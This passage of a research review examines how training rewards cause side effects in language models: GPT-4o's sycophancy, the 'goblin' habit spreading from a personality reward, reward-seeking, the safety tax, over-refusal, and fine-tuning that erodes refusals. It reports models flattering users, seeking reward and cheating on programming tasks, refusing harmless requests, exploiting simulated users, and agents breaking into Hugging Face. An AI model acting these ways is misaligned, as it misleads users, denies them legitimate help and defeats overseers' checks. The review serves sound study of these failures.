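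Critics also objected to using thumbs ratings as a reward at all. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz found no promise from OpenAI to stop using such ratings as a reward. In its account, OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, and in an earlier post it promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. That might reduce the appeal of flattery, but people can also stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with them.

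Mowshowitz also argues that if a new reward signal can weaken an old one, it can bring back a behaviour problem that the developer had already fixed. OpenAI's announced reforms are meant to catch a model that behaves badly after several changes are combined, before it launches. None of them commits the company to measuring how the changes affect one another, which would help it find the cause of the bad behaviour and keep the useful changes.

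### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 2 May, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block it;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more fully whether models follow the Model Spec;
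- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI published the first numbers in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's safety tests. On an offline sycophancy evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

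OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This makes the offline result harder to interpret, since a model can learn to satisfy a grader without losing the underlying tendency. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) that training against visible flattery may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice, though he accepts that the immediate improvement was large. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model was still the company's highest-scoring for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

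Some users found GPT-5 colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. OpenAI had recently added evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT) to its pre-launch review. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse on both than the October version of its predecessor. OpenAI launched it anyway and said it would investigate further. The change in style may have contributed to the worse results, but the addendum does not identify a cause.

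These later documents partly fulfil the promise to disclose limitations, because they report losses as well as gains. But neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders cannot use these documents to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

OpenAI has made clearer progress on testing models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts that covers every policy section of the document. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The set has, on average, fewer than three prompts for each of its 225 focus areas, so the test could easily miss a moderate increase in one kind of behaviour.

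It is less clear how readily OpenAI now blocks a launch over a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it internally, but the company introduced these after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, not in response to the GPT-4o update. For ChatGPT's default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. As in April 2025, the company launched a model despite a warning, which its online results had not confirmed, but this time the online experiments measured undesirable responses rather than what users liked.

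## A personality reward that spread across OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published better evidence about a later, mostly harmless side effect. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using that personality, but the habit spread to ordinary responses too.

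### How OpenAI found the cause

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The habit had appeared without the drop in an evaluation score that usually points to a fault.

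Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI investigated their source. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which made mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's system prompt explains part of this, since it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". People who chose Nerdy may also have asked about fantasy games more than other users did. The difference in frequency helped OpenAI narrow its search for a cause, but it did not show that training was responsible.

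OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had written during RL, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just came up in tasks where scores were high anyway.

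The comparison does not show that the words themselves raised the scores, since responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly affects the outcome of training, because under the covariance law that Lu and Jiang derived, RL makes a feature more common if it tends to accompany high scores, whether or not it causes them.

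To explain the mentions in ordinary responses, OpenAI tracked both words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

### From Nerdy responses to ordinary ones

One would expect this pattern if training strengthened a tendency that both kinds of response share. Suppose "goblin" appears in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.02% of ordinary ones, and training doubles its odds in both. The rates become about 3.9% and 0.04%. The word is still rare in ordinary responses, but those make up nearly all of ChatGPT's output. If the model had learned to use the word more often only when asked to be nerdy, the second rate would have stayed at 0.02%.

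This is much stronger evidence of a side effect than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it includes measurements of both the reward and the behaviour. It is still not an ablation. Something else in the same training run could have made creature words more common both with and without the prompt, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit further, through the reuse of a model's own responses as training data:

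1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses happen to contain a creature word.
3. RL makes such responses more likely, so the word turns up more often in what the model writes during training.
4. The developer collects some of these responses as examples for SFT.
5. A model trained on the examples becomes more likely to use the word.

The fourth step can make the habit appear without the condition that originally limited it. An SFT example contains no record of the reward that shaped it, and the model learns to reproduce the whole response, including the goblin. If a developer reused Nerdy responses without the Nerdy prompt, the next model would learn to use that style by default. OpenAI did not report whether it had done this.

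The habit grows when copying is combined with a reward. With copying alone, a model that imitates a random sample of responses, 0.2% of which mention goblins, should end up mentioning them about 0.2% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that RL doubles the rate in every model generation. If each generation starts from fresh examples with a rate of 0.1%, each ends at 0.2%. But if each generation after the first starts from its predecessor's responses, the rate reaches 0.2%, then 0.4%, then 0.8%.

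After three generations, the reward alone adds 0.1 percentage points and the reuse alone adds nothing, but together they add 0.7, so the interaction accounts for 0.6 points. A developer who tested only the first generation would miss it, because the rate there is 0.2% either way.

The steps in this loop are common in the industry. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new responses, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer trains on the result. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model with SFT and RL, then with SFT on selected model-written responses, then with RL again. A filter that checks only for correctness would keep correct answers that mention goblins.

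OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings support the fourth step of the loop. But OpenAI did not publish what share of the data these examples made up, or compare models trained with and without them, so it is unclear how much the loop added to the direct effect of the reward.

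### A fix that missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.4 Thinking was released on 5 March and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on 23 April, according to the list of evaluations in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*.

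GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Withdrawing the personality had removed the prompt that led to most of the goblin mentions, but it could not undo training's effect on the weights or remove the examples from GPT-5.5's training data.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them, much as it had first patched GPT-4o through its system prompt. The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblins back. A removable instruction is good enough for a verbal tic, but it would be a weak safeguard against behaviour that someone might want to exploit. Waiting a model generation for a fix to the weights would also do more harm in that case.

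OpenAI might have avoided the problem by investigating earlier. It had counted mentions of goblins in November, about five months before GPT-5.5 came out, but did not look for their source until after GPT-5.4. Its eventual fix both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if goblins become rare in later models, that alone will not show which change did more.

### Which traits spread during RL

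In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and its partners published Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for studying how such habits spread. Debate about training pressures has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, which measurements would let researchers compare and test. If developers knew which pressure was making a harmful trait more common, they could address the cause instead of the symptom. The researchers tested the framework in experiments on several RL pipelines and models.

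The basic idea is selection, which the covariance law already describes. For a trait that each response either has or lacks, let p be the share of responses with it, s₁ their average score and s₀ the average score of the others. One small training step of size η then changes p by approximately

Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀).

With a step size of 1 and a score advantage of 0.1, a word found in 1% of responses rises to about 1.1% after one step and about 2% after seven. The formula also implies that a trait the model never shows cannot spread this way, however well it would score.

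Selection for a trait on one set of tasks does not explain why the trait appears in others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that takes a different approach, adds transfer between environments. It models reward-seeking, which is reasoning about how a response will be graded and acting on that reasoning. Responses either involve reward-seeking or rely on skill at the task itself. Each type of response has its own success rate, which improves faster the more the AI model uses that type.

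In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over task skill either by starting out more successful, if task skill improves too slowly to catch up, or by starting level and improving much faster. When a model trains in many environments, progress in one also carries over to similar ones. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task skill, adding environments favours it. When reward-seeking is rarer at the start, training has to be more varied before it dominates.

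This result depends on strong assumptions. For example, the toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that is also thinking about its grader. The post's author calls this probably unrealistic and proposes experiments on small, purpose-built models to measure the quantities involved. However, the framework from Apollo Research and its partners leads to a similar prediction, that for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

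The goblins fit only part of this account. Selection can explain their rise under the Nerdy reward, and transfer can explain their rise elsewhere. But only one known reward gave extra points for goblins. A test that checks whether a program runs neither rewards nor penalises a goblin in the accompanying explanation. More varied training should therefore not favour goblins as it would favour reward-seeking, although it might not remove them either. Varied training gave NVIDIA stable gains, but it could also encourage a model to think about its grader.

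### Traits that are harder to count

OpenAI took about four months to get from the first count of goblin mentions to their cause, even though a text search could find them. Most traits that matter for safety can't be found by searching for a word. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one such trait, reward-seeking, by further training versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preferences more, which suggests that RL had strengthened a trait that ordinary use of the model might not reveal.

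That result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer had published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. The two results do not contradict each other, since o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently, but they leave open which features of an RL run encourage reward-seeking.

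Researchers also have limited success predicting which traits will affect one another. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on an experiment that used SFT instead of RL. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24. Before publishing the data, the group invited outsiders to predict the results.

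The group scored the entries by rank correlation. An uninformative forecast would score about 0, and the best possible forecast would score 0.85. The winning entry scored 0.36, but 672 of its predictions were blank. If the blanks are counted as predictions of no effect, its score falls to 0.28, and an entry based on human psychology ranks first with 0.30. Forecasts this accurate could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but they are not accurate enough to replace the tests.

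## What safety training costs, and whether it lasts

The flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins in later models were side effects of rewards meant to make ChatGPT more pleasant to use. Safety training can also have side effects, such as making a model worse at mathematics or leading it to refuse harmless requests. Estimates of the loss in accuracy range from zero to more than 30 points, and much of this variation seems to come from differences in how researchers carried out the training. Later training can also undo the safety gains.

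### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance models that write a long chain of thought before answering lose from safety training. Other researchers had made their main model, s1.1-32B, by training an ordinary assistant from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason. That reasoning training raised average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

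Huang and colleagues tried to repair the damage with SFT on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while SafeChain has a long chain of thought for each question, written by another reasoning model.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
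| Original assistant | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Huang and colleagues named this loss of accuracy the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable.

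Their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because they tried only two datasets with one training method. Neither dataset included any mathematics to help maintain the model's ability. DirectRefusal also trained the model to reason very briefly, which would hurt its mathematics even if it never refused anything. Training on equally brief reasoning followed by harmless answers would have separated the effect of brief reasoning from that of refusal, but they report no such control.

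Results on two other reasoning models, both built from the same Qwen assistant, suggest that how much accuracy a model loses depends on how well the training data matches the model. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 8 points and did not reduce its harmful answers. The same training lowered a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suspected that familiar examples do less damage.

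Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a 7-billion-weight reasoning model rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on the result. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. This average fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. The model responded safely to 99.5% of harmful prompts after training on the original data and 96.3% after training on the rewritten data. For a second dataset, rewriting raised the reasoning average from 21.1% to 42.3% with no loss of safety. For the third, it raised the average by only 3.4 points.

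Most of the loss from training on DirectRefusal therefore came from how the examples were written. Rewriting them may have changed their length as well as their style, so the experiment does not show which mattered. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained after the rewriting. Some of that may come from excessive training, since Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively.

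Later methods have reduced the loss further. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that, on a small Qwen3 model, SFT on safety data lowered average reasoning performance by 5.5 points and RL lowered it by 2.8. The paper's method trains a model on its own responses and updates it on only a few selected tokens. After this training, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 0.05 points above its starting score.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined safety rewards with mathematics, code and general knowledge in one RL run. Their 7-billion-weight model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Without the reasoning data, it scored 2.5 points lower on competition mathematics and 3.6 points lower on coding. They also trained the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, which lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Teaching a model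 to refuse therefore no longer normally causes a large loss of reasoning ability.

### Refusing harmless requests

A reasoning test cannot detect over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Huang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, but Sun and colleagues found that safety training increased it much more than it reduced reasoning ability. Before safety training, their 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, and afterwards it refused 47.7%. The safety-trained model appears to be the same version that kept its reasoning ability almost intact, because the safety scores match.

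The researchers then added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for recognising and answering them. Over-refusal fell to 22.3%, but the average safety score on two tests of harmful prompts also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1. The main comparison leaves out reasoning scores for this version, so it is unclear whether one model achieved all three aims.

When safety data contains only harmful prompts, a model can do perfectly on it by refusing everything, which easily explains over-refusal. Even when the data also includes harmless prompts, a model may learn to react to superficial features. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) identifies shortcuts based on wording and formatting as an important cause of both over-refusal and lost ability. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions containing "kill" might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

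One remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that make one of them harmful. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced such pairs with a system that removed the harmful terms from 2,500 English prompts, translated the remaining templates and filled the gaps with harmful or harmless terms. The training corpus has about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They used it first for SFT, together with general instruction data, and then for DPO on responses from the SFT-trained model.

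The table shows their results for four finished assistants. Each cell gives the percentage before this training, after SFT and after DPO. The attacks and harmless prompts came from a separate test set in 60 languages.

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
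| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

SFT made three of the four assistants much harder to attack, but it also made three of them refuse more harmless prompts. DPO reversed much of this over-refusal, and both Apertus models ended with less of it than they had at the start. DPO did little to restore mathematics scores, which had fallen by between 7 and 16 points for every assistant.

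Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data, and not only the safety examples, caused some of the mathematics loss. The assistants' developers had already trained them carefully in mathematics, and SFT on weaker material could erode that skill even if the data contained no refusals. The results for Apertus fit this explanation. Its pretrained version, which had no assistant training to lose, fell by only 4.7 points after the same SFT, while the finished assistant fell by 13. Training on the general data alone would show how much of the loss came from the safety examples.

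The over-refusal figures also depend on the test. SFT made Olmo refuse far more of the harmless prompts in the table, but on OR-Bench, an older test of over-refusal, its refusals fell from 52.5% to 26.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the supposedly harmless prompts in OR-Bench are harmful. Their own data has a similar problem, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Some of the new refusals may therefore have been correct.

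Newer models show that a model can resist attacks without refusing many harmless requests. On the same 60-language test, translated attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B 0.4% of the time, and it refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B resisted attacks equally well but refused 31.8%. Qwen3.5-27B refused 17% of the harmless prompts in a second set, however, so even its balance was not reliable. Training methods are also improving. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains a model on its own responses to a written safety policy, reports that the trained model still answered 88.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal.

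### Does safety training survive later training?

A developer who accepts these drawbacks also needs the safety gain to last. Earlier studies of chatbots found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's refusals, and that even ordinary fine-tuning could weaken them. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find the same in models that use software tools, but most of the safety gain survived later training for helpfulness.

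Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without naming the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked for the missing dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

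Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained in five ways: on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on safety and then helpfulness, in the reverse order, and on both together. Half the tasks were used for training and half for testing. Two language models did the scoring, and the one that had not scored a model's training data scored its test, which made it harder for the model to do well by learning one grader's quirks.

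Let S(A) be the safety score after training sequence A. Plaut defined the persistence of safety as

[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)].

A value of 1 means the later helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than if it had trained only on helpfulness. The average was 0.84 whether Plaut let training move the model a little or a lot, and results for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. Later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 on the corresponding measure. The models therefore ended up fairly cautious whichever training came last.

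A less encouraging explanation for this asymmetry is that the helpfulness training had little or no effect. If it had none, safety would have a persistence of exactly 1 and helpfulness exactly 0, which is not far from what Plaut measured. The original models already tended to act at the first opportunity, so helpfulness training may have changed them little. Plaut doubts that the training was ineffective but could not rule it out. A stronger test would use helpfulness training that clearly changes a model's behaviour when the model has not had safety training first.

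Safety training might also last through later RL because RL can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces. Suppose an environment rewards a harmful shortcut. If a model takes the shortcut in 10% of its attempts, every 1,000 attempts will give RL about 100 examples to reinforce. If safety training has reduced that rate to 0.01%, most batches of 1,000 attempts will contain none.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found this kind of protection in one environment. Two 7-billion-weight models without safety training learned to exploit simulated users in harmful ways, while chat models of the same size learned to do so little or not at all. But the direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so a developer cannot count on earlier safety training to protect a model in every RL run.

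### A lasting gain with a lasting cost

Plaut also compared how much each form of training changed safety and helpfulness. Models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives together produced a result near the same line, with no sign of a model that was better on both.

This is compatible with persistence. The line shows which combinations of safety and helpfulness the training produced, while persistence describes how far later training moved a model along it. When such a trade-off holds, a model that keeps its safety gain also keeps its loss in helpfulness. Suppose a model scores 1.0 for safety and 2.4 for helpfulness after helpfulness training alone, and 2.5 and 1.5 after safety training alone. If 84% of the safety gain survives a later round of helpfulness training,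 the safety score ends at 2.26. On a straight line between the two models, the helpfulness score is then 1.64, which means that 84% of the helpfulness loss also remains.

The line is not a limit on what models can do. With the same grader, GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, while the untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.47 and 2.17. Safety and helpfulness were also almost uncorrelated in the responses Plaut collected for training (R² = 0.01), so the training data contained responses that were both safe and helpful, but DPO did not teach the models to imitate them.

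Joint training used only 2,093 to 3,580 pairs of responses for each grader, compared with more than 10,000 for either objective alone. The rule for choosing the pairs may have been a bigger problem, because the preferred response had to beat the other by at least 2 points on the average of the two scores. Since safety runs from 0 to 3, two equally helpful responses can differ by at most 1.5 points on that average. The joint data therefore never paired a careful way of finishing a task with a reckless way that was just as helpful. A model might need such pairs to become safer without becoming less helpful.

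*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes RL that did make this comparison. Its agents could often get more reward by ignoring a restriction, such as a limit on what they had permission to use, but each task also had a solution that respected the rules. During safety training, attempts that broke a rule lost reward, and the rest kept their full reward for the work. This training raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely under restricted permissions from 72.9% to 91.7%, while training on the task reward alone reduced it to 25.0%. Safety training also increased the amount of legitimate work the agents did.

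The two studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so the choice of comparison may not explain why their results differ. But together they make it unlikely that safety and usefulness must conflict in agents. In the metformin example, an agent that looked up the right dose, or asked the patient's doctor, could be both safe and useful.

### Safety training with little or no cost

Evidence that safety training can leave other skills largely unchanged is older than the term "safety tax". *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Its developers trained an 8-billion-weight model by SFT on a mixture of datasets, then repeated the training without the safety data. Including the safety data raised the average safety score from 74.7 to 93.1. The eleven other scores each changed by less than two points, and their average was about half a point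 higher with the safety data.

The paper calls its safety data "generally orthogonal" to the other datasets. This means that removing the data hardly changed test scores, not that the developers measured the angles between weight updates. The word "generally" is needed because adding real conversations between users and chatbots raised the score on a chat test by 4.9 points but lowered safety by 2.1. Tulu 3 was not a long-reasoning model, so the result does not contradict the losses that Huang and colleagues found in such models, but it does show that safety training does not always cause large losses.

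A research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives more recent evidence from commercial models. The team applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also been through RL and other stages. The two groups responded very similarly to ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful. They also cheated at similar rates on a programming task and responded similarly to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour.

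If coupling were strong everywhere, the later stages would probably have shifted at least some of these behaviours considerably. However, similar results before and after RL do not prove that every part of RL was harmless, because some rewards may have damaged safety while others repaired it. RL could also have influenced these behaviours indirectly if the SFT data included responses from earlier Gemini models, much as goblins could pass from one OpenAI model to the next. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It already contrasts with work by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3, in which a trait relevant to safety grew stronger during RL.

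OpenAI has found that safety training can have beneficial side effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, gave two copies of a model the same amount of RL. One trained only on OpenAI's standard data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They ran 53 evaluations that differed from the training conversations, including some on deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and health advice. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

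The most striking transfer came from a model whose 5% was entirely health conversations. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The wider effect depended on the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations when they kept the original mixture of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

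The model trained on beneficial traits showed no loss of ability. It scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. It would be surprising if a few conversations about honesty had improved its programming, and some of the difference may be due to chance, because the published error estimates cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The safety gains were measured on a wider range of tests, but repeated training runs would make them more convincing too.

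The model trained on beneficial traits refused slightly more everyday requests than the standard version did (2.7% compared with 1.5%). It still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only prompts that both models had answered, so refusals do not explain the main result.

The gains also seemed to last. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to give bad medical advice and measured their performance on five health evaluations. The standard model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the other model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. In another test, fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice lowered its score on a general test of misalignment by 0.08 if it had been through RL on beneficial traits, and by 0.36 if it had been through no RL. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the beneficial traits, because ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

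### What seems to decide the cost

The best-tested influence on how much ability a model loses in safety training is how closely the training examples resemble what it would have written itself. Xie and colleagues recovered 30 points of reasoning accuracy by rewording one dataset. *EOPSA* and *PolicyAlign* train models on their own responses and report little loss of other abilities. RL also trains models on their own responses, but in *EOPSA* the small model still lost almost 3 points with ordinary RL.

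Training other skills in the same run also helps, as Sun and colleagues did and the developers of Tulu 3 had done earlier. But adding general data is not enough by itself. When Neuwinger and colleagues did so, their assistants still became worse at mathematics. The general data probably has to be about as good as the data that first taught the model those skills. The model's original developer can meet that requirement more easily than someone who trains the model further after release.

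Over-refusal depends more on what the model must learn to distinguish in the safety data. If the data contains only harmful prompts, the model can do well in training by refusing everything. That strategy fails when the data also contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, and Sun and colleagues reduced over-refusal by more than half by including them. Including them doesn't always work, since Olmo trained on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and still became much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

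Safety training may bring wider benefits the more the new behaviour has in common with other things people want from the model. Answering a medical question honestly and reporting honestly that code is failing could draw on the same habit, which would explain why training on OpenAI's health conversations reduced cheating in programming. Refusing to help build a weapon has little to do with algebra, so training a model to refuse should at best leave its mathematics unchanged. Asking permission before acting conflicts directly with finishing the task, unless the agent can find a safe way to do both.

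These explanations come mostly from comparing different experiments, most of which used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Each experiment also treated safety training as a single package, so none measured whether two changes that have small side effects on their own, such as better refusals and more honest reporting, still have small side effects when a developer makes both.

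## Preference data that weakened refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that later training can weaken refusals. The researchers overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data also weakened safeguards, but to a lesser extent.

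Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the damage depends on how closely the later data resembles the safety data. They built chat models from pretrained versions of Llama 2, giving each one 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the examples most similar to a later task, the least similar, or a random selection, measuring similarity from a model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned each model on one of two harmless datasets, general instructions or summaries of chats. Afterwards, models with the most similar safety data gave unsafe answers to 3 to 10 percentage points more of the harmful test prompts than models with the least similar data. The largest gap was between 80.3% and 70.0%, for 13-billion-weight models fine-tuned on chat summaries.

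However, similarity is only a rough guide. With the general instructions, random safety examples led to more unsafe answers than the most similar ones in three of four comparisons. The amount of safety data could matter more. When the same 13-billion-weight model had all 7,700 safety examples, 53.3% of its answers were unsafe after training on chat summaries.

### A side effect of preference optimisation

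A developer's own preference training can also weaken refusals. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the non-profit laboratory Ai2 made for its Olmo 3 models. The researchers work with Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting the internal activity of neural networks. They compared four models before and after DPO. Three were trained on Dolci, and the fourth, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, was trained on about 337,000 pairs from Tulu 3.

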